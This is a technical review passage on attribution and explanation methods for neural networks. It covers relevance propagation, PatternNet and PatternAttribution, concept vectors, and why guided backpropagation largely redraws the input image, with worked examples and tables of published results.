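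Under the basic rule, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed to the unit's sum. If x_i is the value of unit i, w_ij is its weight on unit j in the next layer and z_j is the sum of all the inputs to j, then

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

The three-pixel network used earlier, with pixel values of 5, 2 and 4 and a class score of 6, illustrates the rule. The whole score comes from the first filter output, so that output receives a relevance of 6. Its value is the first pixel minus the second, 5 − 2 = 3. The first pixel therefore receives 5/3 of 6, which is 10, and the second receives −2/3 of 6, which is −4. The third pixel receives nothing.

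The rule has two practical difficulties. Most units also add a constant, the bias, which absorbs some of the relevance. If the bias supplies a quarter of a unit's sum, a quarter of its relevance never reaches the pixels. The shares can also become huge when large positive and negative contributions almost cancel. With contributions of 100 and −99, the two inputs receive 100 times and −99 times the unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues suggested adding a small number to the denominator, or dividing up positive and negative contributions separately.

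### The same result as gradient times input

The relevances in the three-pixel example, (10, −4, 0), equal the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. In 2016, Kindermans and colleagues proved that the basic rule gives the gradient times the input in any network whose only nonlinear steps are rectifiers and max-pooling. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) also proves this. Bach and colleagues had already stressed that their method differs from one based on derivatives, because it also works for units whose output has no derivative.

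Both proofs treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. They work backwards from the output, f, whose relevance is its own value. Suppose the claim already holds for the units of one layer, so that R_j = x_j ∂f/∂x_j. An active rectifier passes its sum on unchanged, so z_j = x_j. Inserting both into the rule gives

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / x_j) × x_j ∂f/∂x_j = x_i Σ_j w_ij ∂f/∂x_j = x_i ∂f/∂x_i

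The values x_j cancel, and the last step uses the chain rule. Inactive rectifiers output zero and pass on neither relevance nor gradient. The claim therefore also holds for the layer below, and so on down to the pixels.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for deep neural networks*, explained why rectifiers are a special case. Relevance propagation replaces the slope of each nonlinear step with the ratio of its output to its input. For a rectifier, the ratio and the slope are both 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, returns about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance propagation gave no meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoids, and suspected that such large ratios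 were why. The equivalence also doesn't extend to the variant that divides up positive and negative contributions separately.

At any given image, a rectifier network performs the same calculation as some linear model, and the proof implies that, for the networks it covers, the basic rule of relevance propagation divides up that calculation correctly. But the attribution then has the same weakness as in the two-input example, where gradient times input gave −2 to an input without signal.

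### The data model behind each rule

Kindermans and colleagues used Haufe and colleagues' forward model to show what each explanation rule assumes about the data. They built on deep Taylor decomposition, Montavon and colleagues' framework for relevance propagation. It compares each unit's input with a reference point at which the unit's output is zero, and attributes the output to the difference between the two. Choosing a reference point therefore means treating that point as the distractor and the difference as the signal.

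The basic rule uses a reference point of zero, so it treats the whole input as signal. The w²-rule moves from the input along the direction of the weights until the output is zero, and so assumes that the signal lies in that direction. A new a-rule estimated the pattern from data with Haufe and colleagues' formula. Applied to the two-input example, with an input of (2.5, 2), the rules give these results:

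| Rule | Assumed signal | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) |
| w²-rule | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| a-rule | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

All three attributions add up to the correct output of 0.5, so we can't tell from the total which is right. Only the a-rule recovers the true signal, because the other two don't account for how the inputs vary together.

Kindermans and colleagues wrote that saliency maps and the deconvnet share the w²-rule's assumption that the data vary along the gradient. This criticism is fair if someone uses the visualisation to find the signal, as Zeiler and Fergus did with the deconvnet. Someone who uses a saliency map only to describe how the output would respond to small changes in the input doesn't need that assumption.

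### Handwritten digits with growing noise

In the 2016 paper, Kindermans and colleagues also tried the rules on a network with a single hidden layer of 200 rectifier units, which classified handwritten digits from MNIST. They added random noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.8 to the pixel values, which ranged from 0 to 1. For the w²-rule and the a-rule, they used modified versions that pass relevance only to active units.

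Without noise, the basic rule produced very crisp pictures of the digits, but they got steadily worse as the noise increased. Part of the crispness came from multiplying by the input, because a blank pixel has a value of zero and so gets no relevance, whatever its gradient. If noise raises that pixel's value to 0.4 and its gradient is 0.3, its relevance becomes 0.12 and the noise shows up in the picture. The saliency map had a noisy background even before noise was added to the input, but it changed little as the noise increased, which suggested that the network kept using the same pixels.

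The other two rules were also less sensitive to noise. The w²-rule gave positive relevance to the entire image, including the edges. The a-rule concentrated relevance in the centre, where the digits differ from one another, and often gave more relevance to the black areas beside a digit than to the digit itself. For a handwritten four, both the a-rule and the saliency map marked the gaps at the top and bottom. These gaps contain no ink, but marking them makes sense because filling them would turn the four into a nine or an eight.

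The test confirms that the basic rule's sharp outlines depend on clean images with blank backgrounds. It is weaker evidence for the argument about distractors, because the added noise was independent from pixel to pixel, and such noise doesn't make a filter diverge from its pattern. Kindermans and colleagues also compared the pictures by eye, in one small network, and called the evaluation preliminary. They asked for benchmark tasks in which the relevant part of the input is known in advance, and in 2017 they learned patterns for much deeper networks.

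## 2017: PatternNet and PatternAttribution separate function, signal and attribution

The a-rule of 2016 needs a pattern for every unit, and it was first tried on a network with a single hidden layer. In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues estimated patterns for VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. They also explained why earlier methods gave such different pictures. Some are meant to describe the function, some to find the signal and some to divide up the output, and most of them don't do this correctly even for a linear model.

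### Where the earlier methods belong

A linear model computes y = w·x from an input x = s + d, where s is the signal and d is the distractor. If training succeeds, the weights cancel the distractor, so w·d = 0 and w·s = y. The function is w, and the signal is s = ay, where a is the pattern. Kindermans and colleagues compute the attribution, w ⊙ s, by multiplying the weights and the signal entry by entry.

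| Aim | Correct answer for a linear model | Earlier methods | What they return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | w | Input gradient | w |
| Signal | ay | Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | A multiple of w |
| Attribution | w ⊙ ay | Relevance propagation, basic rule | w ⊙ x |

The function, signal and attribution can look quite different even when all three are correct. Suppose the pattern is (1, 0.5) and the distractor is (1, 1), which makes the filter (2, −2). For y = 0.5, the signal is (0.5, 0.25) and the attribution is (1, −0.5). The second input contains some of the signal, but its weight is negative, so its contribution to the output is negative.

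The table sorts the methods by what their inventors wanted them to show. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to find the input pattern that had caused an activation, which is the signal. In a model without rectifiers, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both reduce to the gradient, so they return the filter instead. The same picture would be correct as a description of the function. Relevance propagation fails for another reason, which is that w ⊙ x includes the distractor's contributions, w ⊙ d. Kindermans and colleagues blame these for the noisy look of maps made with the basic rule.

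Baehrens and colleagues' Parzen method doesn't fit neatly into the table, because it computes a gradient but returns something closer to a pattern.

### Measuring what an estimator leaves out

Nobody knows the true signal in a photograph, so Kindermans and colleagues needed another way to judge an estimate of it. The conditions w·s = y and w·d = 0 are not enough, because infinitely many signals satisfy them and each gives a different picture. With a filter w = (1, −1), for example, the directions u = (1, 0), (0, −1) and (3, 2) all satisfy w·u = 1, so uy is a possible signal for each of them.

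Their extra requirement is that the part an estimator discards should contain no information about the output. If S(x) is the estimated signal, the discarded part is x − S(x). They look for the weights v that best predict the output from it, and define the quality of the estimator as

ρ(S) = 1 − max_v corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

A score of 1 means that no linear prediction from the discarded part works at all. Ordinary least-squares regression gives the best v.

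The two-input example from the last section shows how the measure behaves. Its first input is y + e and its second is e. Let y have a variance of 1 and e a variance of 4.

| Estimated signal | Discarded part, in both inputs | Best correlation with y | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0)y, the pattern | e | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, −0.5)y, the filter's direction | 0.5y + e | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| (3, 2)y | −2y + e | 0.71 | 0.29 |

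The measure picks out the pattern here, but it has two weaknesses. It only penalises leaving signal out, so an estimator that keeps the whole input, including the distractor, is not penalised, because it discards nothing from which the output could be predicted. The scores also depend on how well the interference hides the missing signal. If the variance of e rises from 4 to 16, the filter's score improves from 0.76 to 0.88, although its direction is as wrong as before.

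### Four ways to estimate the signal

Kindermans and colleagues compared four estimators, two of them implicit in earlier methods.

- The identity estimator, S(x) = x, treats everything as signal, as the basic rule of relevance propagation does.
- The filter-based estimator, S(x) = w(w·x)/(w·w), assumes that the signal lies along the weights, as do the w²-rule, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation.
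- The linear estimator, S(x) = a(w·x), uses one pattern per unit, a = Cov(x, y)/Var(y), which is Haufe and colleagues' formula for a single output.
- The two-component estimator uses one pattern, a₊, when the unit fires and another, a₋, when it is silent.

The linear estimator follows directly from the quality measure. Like Haufe and colleagues' forward model, the measure requires that the remainder not covary with the output. But covariance summarises all inputs together, so this condition allows more than one solution.

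The choice between solutions matters when a unit has a rectifier, which sets every negative value to zero. Training then only has to make the filter cancel interference for inputs that make the unit fire, because differences among the other inputs don't affect the layers above. The signal and the distractor can therefore differ between the two groups of inputs, and a single pattern mixes them. Kindermans and colleagues still estimate a₋, because otherwise the discarded part would contain information about whether the unit fired.

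For their formula, let E₊ denote an average over only the inputs with w·x > 0, and let y be the unit's value before the rectifier. Then

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w·E₊[xy] − w·E₊[x]E[y])

The numerator is the contribution of the firing inputs to the covariance, divided by their share of the data. The denominator scales the pattern so that w·a₊ = 1. The formula for a₋ is the same but uses the silent inputs. If the relation between input and output is the same for firing and silent inputs, the two patterns are equal and the result is the linear estimator.

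Here is a unit for which they differ. Its filter is again (1, −1), and y takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often. When the unit fires, the signal is in the first input, and when it is silent, the signal is in the second:

- Firing: x = (1, 0)y + (1, 1)e
- Silent: x = (0, −1)y + (1, 1)e

The interference e is independent of y. Both average zero, and y has variance 5. Among the firing inputs, E₊[xy] is (5, 0), so a₊ is (1, 0). Among the silent inputs, the same average is (0, −5), so a₋ is (0, −1). The linear estimator averages over both groups and gives (0.5, −0.5), which is the direction of the filter.

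For y = 3 and e = 2, the input is (5, 2). The two-component estimator gives the correct signal, (3, 0), while the linear estimator gives (1.5, −1.5), yet both have a perfect quality score. The linear estimator discards e + |y|/2 from both coordinates of each input. This amount rises with y among the firing inputs and falls with y among the silent ones, so the two trends cancel. An estimator can therefore get a perfect score while being wrong for every input that makes the unit fire.

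### Two new backward passes

PatternNet turns these estimates into a picture of the signal. It runs the same backward pass as the input gradient, with the weights replaced by patterns. If a_ij is the entry for input i in the firing pattern of unit j, and b_j is the value that arrives at unit j from above, then

b_i = Σ_j a_ij b_j

where the sum covers only the units that fired. As in the gradient calculation, a silent unit passes nothing down, so the picture uses only the firing patterns. Max-pooling and the rectifiers work as they do for the gradient. PatternNet doesn't need the extra rectification that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation apply to the backward values.

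PatternAttribution instead passes down relevance, using the product of weight and pattern:

R_i = Σ_j w_ij a_ij R_j

PatternAttribution is a deep Taylor decomposition whose reference point is the distractor estimated from the data. Because w·a₊ = 1, the shares of relevance that a unit passes to its inputs add up to the unit's own relevance. The total can still shrink from one layer to the next, because inactive units in the layer below don't pass on the shares they receive. Biases receive no relevance, because a constant doesn't vary with the output.

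*Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) implements PatternNet and PatternAttribution as gradient calculations with substituted weights. Once the patterns have been computed, each picture takes one backward pass. Alber's example of LIME, by contrast, runs the network on 1,000 altered copies of an image and fits a simple model to the outputs.

Estimating the patterns takes longer. Kindermans and colleagues used the first half of the ImageNet training images, which took three to four hours on four graphics processors. Evaluating one estimator with the quality measure took about 24 hours, because every filter needs its own regression. They fitted these regressions on the second half of the training images and computed all results on the 50,000 validation images, so neither the patterns nor the regressions were tested on images they had been fitted to.

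### Which estimator did best, layer by layer

As a baseline, Kindermans and colleagues estimated the signal with random directions, which removed almost none of the information about the output. The filter-based estimator removed some of it in the first layer, where filters apparently resemble patterns, but in higher layers it was little better than a random direction. They concluded that the assumption behind the deconvnet and guided backpropagation is not valid.

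This is strong evidence about individual filters but less direct evidence about guided backpropagation as a whole. The measure tests one unit at a time, while a guided backpropagation image combines thousands of units and applies an extra rule for negative values. Errors in individual units could add up or partly cancel.

The two estimators based on data did much better in every layer. They were about equally good in all but one of the convolutional layers. In the fully connected layers, the linear estimator left considerable correlation behind, and the two-component estimator was clearly better.

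### Removing patches from the image

In the second test, Kindermans and colleagues evaluated the attribution for the whole network with a version of Samek and colleagues' removal test, again using patches of 9 by 9 pixels. They ranked the patches by total attribution. At each of 100 steps, they replaced one more patch with its average colour instead of random pixels, and they recorded how quickly the network's probability for its original class fell.

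The two-component estimator performed best by a large margin, and a random order performed worst, as expected. Between them, the identity estimator did slightly better than the filter-based estimator, and the linear estimator did worse than both. This ranking fits poorly with the argument from linear models, because the linear estimator is the only one of these three that gives the right answer in the two-input example. It had also left out far less signal than the filter-based estimator when Kindermans and colleagues examined units separately.

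One possible reason is that the test scores maps on something other than the signal. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a two-input classifier with correlated noise and showed that the pattern gives no importance to an input that only helps to cancel noise. Removing inputs and measuring the loss of performance does give it importance. The same happens in the two-input example with variances of 1 and 4. Setting the second input to its average raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4, compared with 5 for the first input. A map that shows the signal perfectly would rank the second input last and would lose marks for this in a removal test.

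That can't be the whole explanation, because the two-component estimator also uses patterns and came first. A more likely cause is that the linear estimator averages its pattern over all inputs, including those for which the unit is silent, while a backward pass goes only through units that fired. The quality measure doesn't necessarily reflect this difference. The weak results in the fully connected layers also matter, because those layers are at the top of VGG-16, so the backward pass goes through them first and carries any error down to all the others. Kindermans and colleagues did not test the two causes separately.

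The visualisations were consistent with the ranking. On one example image, the linear estimator gave a dense attribution and a signal that reproduced colour poorly, while the two-component estimator gave a crisp attribution and a signal that resembled the photograph. Kindermans and colleagues counted this resemblance as a success for PatternNet, but it is weak evidence by itself because the identity estimator's signal is the photograph.

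### A test by other researchers

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, compared PatternAttribution with other attribution methods on VGG-16, using the patterns estimated by Kindermans and colleagues. They removed square tiles from each image in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. If a map is good, the class probability falls quickly in the first order and slowly in the second. Their score is the area between the two probability curves, so a random order gets zero.

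They also checked how well each map located the object. If the box around an object contained n pixels, they took the n highest values in the map and calculated the share that fell inside the box.

| Method | Removal, 8 by 8 tiles | Removal, 14 by 14 tiles | Share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Saliency map | 0.326 | 0.362 | 0.393 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.399 |
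| PatternAttribution | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.404 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.399 |
| Schulz and colleagues' own method | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.593 |

PatternAttribution was better than the saliency map, but the large margin from 2017 was gone. Guided backpropagation, whose assumption about the signal had failed the correlation test, did slightly better than PatternAttribution in the removal test and slightly worse with the boxes. The 2017 removal test had compared the four estimators only with one another and a random order, so it could not have shown this. Schulz and colleagues chose the settings of their method by its score on the removal test, which gave it an advantage there.

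Removal tests count inputs that merely cancel noise as important, so these results don't refute the claim that PatternAttribution finds the signal. But they leave the correlation measure and linear examples as the main evidence for it. Schulz and colleagues also observed that PatternAttribution, like guided backpropagation, tends to highlight edges.

### Does the linear argument extend to deep networks?

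A method's failure on a linear model is a good reason to distrust it, but using the linear theory to build a method for deep networks is harder to justify because that requires further assumptions.

The theory assumes that a filter has cancelled the distractor. For a complete classifier, Haufe and colleagues recommend checking this by measuring how accurate its predictions are. A hidden unit has no correct answer to compare its output with, so whatever varies with that output counts as signal, including any part of the distractor that the unit failed to remove. A PatternNet picture may therefore contain material that later layers discard.

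Both methods also treat units independently, and Kindermans and colleagues describe the complete explanation as a superposition of single-unit explanations. Adding these explanations together can overstate the signal, even in a network without rectifiers. Suppose two hidden units both recover y in the two-input example, and the output is their average. Each hidden unit rises by 1 when the output rises by 1, so the output's pattern is (1, 1). PatternNet passes the full value y back to both units, and each projects it to (y, 0). The sum is (2y, 0), twice the true signal. With ten such units it would be ten times the signal, so features that many units detect would look brighter than features that only a few detect.

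When units are correlated but not exact copies, Haufe and colleagues' formula for several outputs prevents this double counting because it includes the covariances between the outputs. With that formula, multiplying the patterns of successive linear layers gives exactly the pattern of the whole model. Estimating each pattern separately is much simpler, but is correct in general only if the units in a layer are uncorrelated. PatternAttribution is less affected by the problem. In the example, it multiplies each pattern entry by the unit's weight of 0.5, so the total is (y, 0).

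*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* also extends the linear theory, but to the whole model rather than single units. It approximates the model linearly around a given input and computes a pattern for the approximation. In its small example, the inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Its rate of change with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is rarely zero, even though x₃ contains only interference. The pattern for the local approximation gives x₃ an importance of zero.

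### Patterns and the statistics of photographs

A pattern combines the network's weights with the covariances of the data, so a picture made from patterns depends on the data as well as the network. For example, a unit with weights of (0, 1, 0) reads only the middle one of three pixels. If all pixels have a variance of 1 and neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, the unit's pattern is (0.9, 1, 0.9). PatternNet would show all three pixels, though changing only the outer two would not affect the unit's output.

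The picture correctly shows where the signal appears, because the outer pixels tend to be bright when the unit's output is high. But their brightness comes from the smoothness of photographs. PatternAttribution multiplies the pattern by the weights and gives (0, 1, 0), so at a single unit it never marks an input that the unit doesn't use. In this respect it shows more about the network than PatternNet does.

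Because the patterns are estimated from data, they need to be estimated again when the inputs or the weights change. If a hospital used VGG-16 on X-rays with its weights unchanged, it could compute the input gradient for a given X-ray without new data, but patterns estimated from holiday photographs would no longer describe the inputs. Schulz and colleagues left PatternAttribution out of a test with random weights because they would have had to estimate new patterns. Later researchers who ran such tests found that its maps were insensitive to the later layers.

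The pictures still depend on the network. The weights determine each unit's output, and therefore which inputs covary with it, and the forward pass determines which units take part. But a sharp PatternNet picture isn't evidence that the network has learned the details it shows, because the covariances alone can fill in pixels that the network ignores.

### Concept directions in hidden layers

Researchers have since applied the distinction between filters and patterns to concept activation vectors, which are directions inside a network that stand for a concept. The usual way to find one is to train a linear classifier to separate a hidden layer's activations for images with and without the concept, such as a band-aid, and use the classifier's weights as the vector. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Navigating Neural Space* that these weights are a filter, so other features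 in the images can shift their direction away from the concept's.

They proposed the pattern instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the difference between the average activations for images with and without the concept. If a share p of the images contains the concept, the covariance of the activations with the label is p(1 − p) times this difference. Dividing by the variance of the label, which is also p(1 − p), leaves the difference. The objection that covariances describe the images instead of the network is weaker here, because the network produced the activations.

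Pahde and colleagues tested this with concepts they controlled. For example, they printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, which encouraged networks to use the timestamp as a shortcut. They then compared each vector with the change in activations when they added the concept to an image. Patterns matched this change better than filters in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three data sets. The comparison somewhat favours patterns, because the reference is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. Filters were better at detecting whether a concept was present.

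The choice of vector can change a conclusion about a network. One common test measures the share of images for which a small step along the concept vector raises a class score. If the score has the gradient (1, −1) and the concept's direction is (1, 1), the true sensitivity is 1 − 1 = 0. A filter tilted to (1, 0.5) would give 0.5, wrongly suggesting that the concept matters. In a test with synthetic birds, where a single body part defined each class and the networks had to use it, patterns showed the full dependence in all three network designs, while filters showed it in only one.

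Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks to ignore a concept's direction. In VGG-16, the timestamp's share of the relevance fell from 62% to 26% when the direction was a pattern, but only to 55% when it was the weights of a support vector machine. In ResNet-18, another standard network, the pattern raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 54% to 73% but lowered it on clean images from 84% to 76%. With the support vector machine's weights, accuracy was 59% on images with timestamps and 82% on clean images.

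Differences between averages are now common in this kind of work. *ConEx* (2026) uses them to map where a concept appears in an image. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas trained 150 linear classifiers to recognise which hidden states of language models lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. The classifiers' patterns pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the class averages, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The classifiers' weights had a similarity of 0.30 or less to that difference.

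A direction that describes a concept well may not be the best one for changing a model's behaviour. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a continuous range of directions between a filter and the difference of averages in three language models. They used each direction to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, and to steer the model by adding the direction to its hidden state. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detection was. But for sentiment, a direction in between steered the models 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference of averages. This advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for detection and steering.

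## 2016 to 2018: sharp maps as image recovery

Kindermans and colleagues explained why guided backpropagation can miss the signal, but not why its pictures look so convincing. One clue is that the pictures barely change with the class being explained. In a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, guided backpropagation highlighted both animals whichever class Selvaraju and colleagues chose, and they called the two pictures "indistinguishable". As one would expect, their online workers couldn't tell which class a picture was for. Between 2016 and 2018, two research groups traced both the sharpness and the low class sensitivity to the backward pass, which largely redraws the photograph.

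### Eight ways to run a network backwards

A backward pass needs a starting point, such as a class score, and usually a record of the forward pass. The record can include the max-pooling switches and the rectifier masks, which mark the rectifiers that were active. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) investigated whether the resulting picture depends more on the starting point or on the record.

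They first built eight backward passes by combining three two-way choices. Each pass could use the switches or put each value in the centre of its pooling neighbourhood, apply the masks or ignore them, and set negative backward values to zero or keep them. The gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation are three of the eight. For a photograph of a trilobite, clear edges appeared only in the four versions that set negative values to zero. The masks made the pictures much sharper, while the switches made only a slight difference.

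Mahendran and Vedaldi then kept the record from one photograph fixed and changed the starting point. In AlexNet (Krizhevsky and colleagues' 2012 network), they started from the most active unit in a layer, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, especially for deep layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the pictures depend mainly on the record and reveal little about individual units.

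This is a problem if the deconvnet is meant to show what excites a particular unit, as it originally was, because a different unit could have produced nearly the same picture from the same photograph. Activation maximisation avoids this problem because it starts from random noise, and the masks and switches change as the image changes.

Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the record of switches and masks to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The image's edges are still recognisable if random numbers replace the amplitudes but the phases are kept. Switches and masks likewise store where filters responded but not how strongly, which is enough to redraw the edges.

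They also trained other networks to rebuild photographs from AlexNet's output and parts of the record, to measure how much information about the photograph the record contains. Compared with using the masks alone, the error was 36% lower with the switches alone and 46% lower with both. The switches therefore contain more information about the photograph, although the masks sharpen the pictures more. Apparently the fixed rules of a backward pass leave much of the information in the switches unused.

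### The foreground object, whatever the class

Gradient and guided backpropagation maps from a trained network tend to emphasise the main object, so they are not plain copies of the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 4,276 photographs in which the foreground object was marked. They used each map as the starting point for the GrabCut algorithm, much as Simonyan and colleagues had done with GraphCut. As a baseline, they also started GrabCut from the same blob for every photograph. The table gives the average overlap between the result and the marked object, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together.

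| Starting point | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Fixed blob, no network | 46.3% | 46.3% |

The blob's score suggests that much of the overlap comes from GrabCut and from where photographers tend to place objects. Saliency maps and guided backpropagation add about ten percentage points. The deconvnet adds only two, and it labelled fewer pixels correctly than the blob. Since the deconvnet is the only one of the three that does not use the masks, Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that information about the foreground comes from the masks.

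The networks were trained on fewer than half of the 445 object categories in this test. They had therefore learned something about objects in general, and the masks reflect it whichever class score the backward pass starts from.

### A network with random weights

Mahendran and Vedaldi's evidence came from experiments. Nie, Zhang and Patel gave a mathematical explanation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), proving that guided backpropagation approximately redraws the input image when applied to an untrained network.

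Their network has three layers: the image, a convolutional layer of N filters followed by rectifiers, and the class scores. Each filter w_i has p weights. At position j it covers a patch of the image, y_j, which contains p pixel values. A class score is

S = Σ_i Σ_j v_ij max(0, w_i·y_j)

where v_ij is the weight between filter i at position j and the class score. Every weight in the network is an independent random number from a normal distribution with a mean of zero.

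In the backward pass, each method sums the filters at every position with weights v_ij, places the sum where the patch was and adds up the overlapping results. Because the rectifier rules differ, the input gradient includes only filters that fired, the deconvnet only filters with a positive v_ij, and guided backpropagation only filters that meet both conditions.

A patch of two pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose its pixel values are (2, 1) and eight filters point in evenly spaced directions. The output weights for class A are arbitrary, and those for class B are their negatives.

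| Filter | Value before the rectifier | Weight for class A | Weight for class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 2.1 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.7, −0.7) | 0.7 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| (−0.7, −0.7) | −2.1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−0.7, 0.7) | −0.7 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The first four filters fire. For class A, guided backpropagation adds (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two that also have positive weights. The three methods give:

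| Method | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (−0.4, 1) | (0.4, −1) |
| Deconvnet | (−0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, −0.3) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0) |

Guided backpropagation roughly follows the direction of the patch for both classes, even though the classes have opposite weights. The other two methods reverse direction when the class changes, and neither follows the patch.

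### Why the filters add up to the image

With more filters, the match becomes closer. Each filter has a component along the patch and a component perpendicular to it. Whether the filter fires depends only on the first, which has to be positive. Among the filters that fire, the perpendicular components are equally likely to point either way, so they cancel on average. The components along the patch are all positive and can't cancel. If the weights have a standard deviation of c, and silent filters count as zero, the average is

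E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) × y/|y|

where 1(w·y > 0) is 1 if the filter fires and 0 if it doesn't. The average filter therefore points exactly along the patch, with a length of about 0.4c.

The output weights are independent of the filters, so the average contribution is the average output weight times the average filter:

| Method | Average output weight | Average filter | Average contribution |
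|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0.4c along the patch | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0.4c | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.4c | 0.4c along the patch | 0.16c² along the patch |

The gradient averages to zero because positive and negative output weights cancel. The deconvnet also averages to zero because it includes silent filters, which point away from the patch and cancel those that fired. Guided backpropagation avoids both cancellations, so its sum grows in proportion to the number of filters, N, while the random deviations grow only with √N. With enough filters, the patches combine into the image. The other two methods leave only the deviations, which look like random noise.

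The theorem's formula contains y/|y|, so each patch contributes equally however dim it is. To obtain the image itself, Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same length |y|, and they ignore the borders. For a real photograph, the formula gives a version in which dim areas are relatively brighter. The proof also uses normally distributed weights, but *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends it to any weight distribution that is the same in all directions.

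The saliency map is noisy because a network with random weights computes a random function, and its gradient correctly describes that function. Adebayo and colleagues give an example of a single random filter whose gradient does show edges. This is consistent with the theorem, because their network adds up all the outputs with the same positive weight, which prevents the cancellation that would otherwise remove the image from the gradient.

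### Small filters and max-pooling

Nie and colleagues estimate that a network needs about p/ε² filters to keep the error in the average filter below ε, where p is the number of weights in each filter and some smaller factors are left out. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires 27/0.01 = 2,700 filters, which they describe as on the order of a thousand. This estimate is an upper bound, and a picture can be recognisable with a much larger error.

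In a fully connected layer, which has no small local filters, every unit has a weight for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image. The same formula then gives about 15 million hidden units, which is impractical. Guided backpropagation therefore produces clear pictures partly because engineers chose small local filters before any training.

Max-pooling helps the deconvnet in a similar way. A rectifier's output is positive if its filter fired and zero otherwise, so the largest value in a pooling neighbourhood usually comes from a filter that fired. The switches send the backward values to the position of that largest value. This removes most filters that did not fire from the sum, so the deconvnet behaves almost like guided backpropagation.

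If no filter in a neighbourhood fires, the max-pooling switch still selects one, and if several fire, it selects only one. A deconvnet with max-pooling can therefore never recover the image perfectly, however many filters it has. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may cause the texture-like patterns in its pictures.

The argument also explains why the deconvnet had worked poorly in the networks without pooling that Springenberg and colleagues and Samek and colleagues examined.

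### Tests on untrained networks

Nie and colleagues tested the theory on a photograph of a tabby cat. Their random three-layer network had 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which moved two pixels at a time. As predicted, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the deconvnet and the saliency map gave only noise. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods gave noise. Adding max-pooling to the convolutional network made the deconvnet's picture readable but did not change the results of the other two.

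They also varied the size of the networks, using a smaller image of 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected one. Even with 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with only 64 filters. But the p/ε² formula predicts a smaller error for 70,000 units and 12,288 pixel values than for 64 filters with 147 weights each. The convolutional network probably does better because each pixel lies under about 12 overlapping positions of a 7 by 7 filter, so the errors from different positions partly cancel.

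Depth made little difference. Nie and colleagues show that in a deep random network, the values arriving at the first layer's filters are approximately independent random numbers with a mean of zero, so they can replace the output weights v_ij in the theorem. In a VGG-16 network with random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced fine details of the cat, and the saliency map was again noise. ResNet-50 gave similar results with some grid-like texture, possibly because of its connections that skip layers.

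### What training changes

Trained filters cover some directions better than others. Many filters in the first layer respond to edges, so a patch of plain sky may activate none of them. Nie and colleagues call the directions that no filter covers "dead zones". A patch in a dead zone disappears from the picture, and later layers remove more patches, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image.

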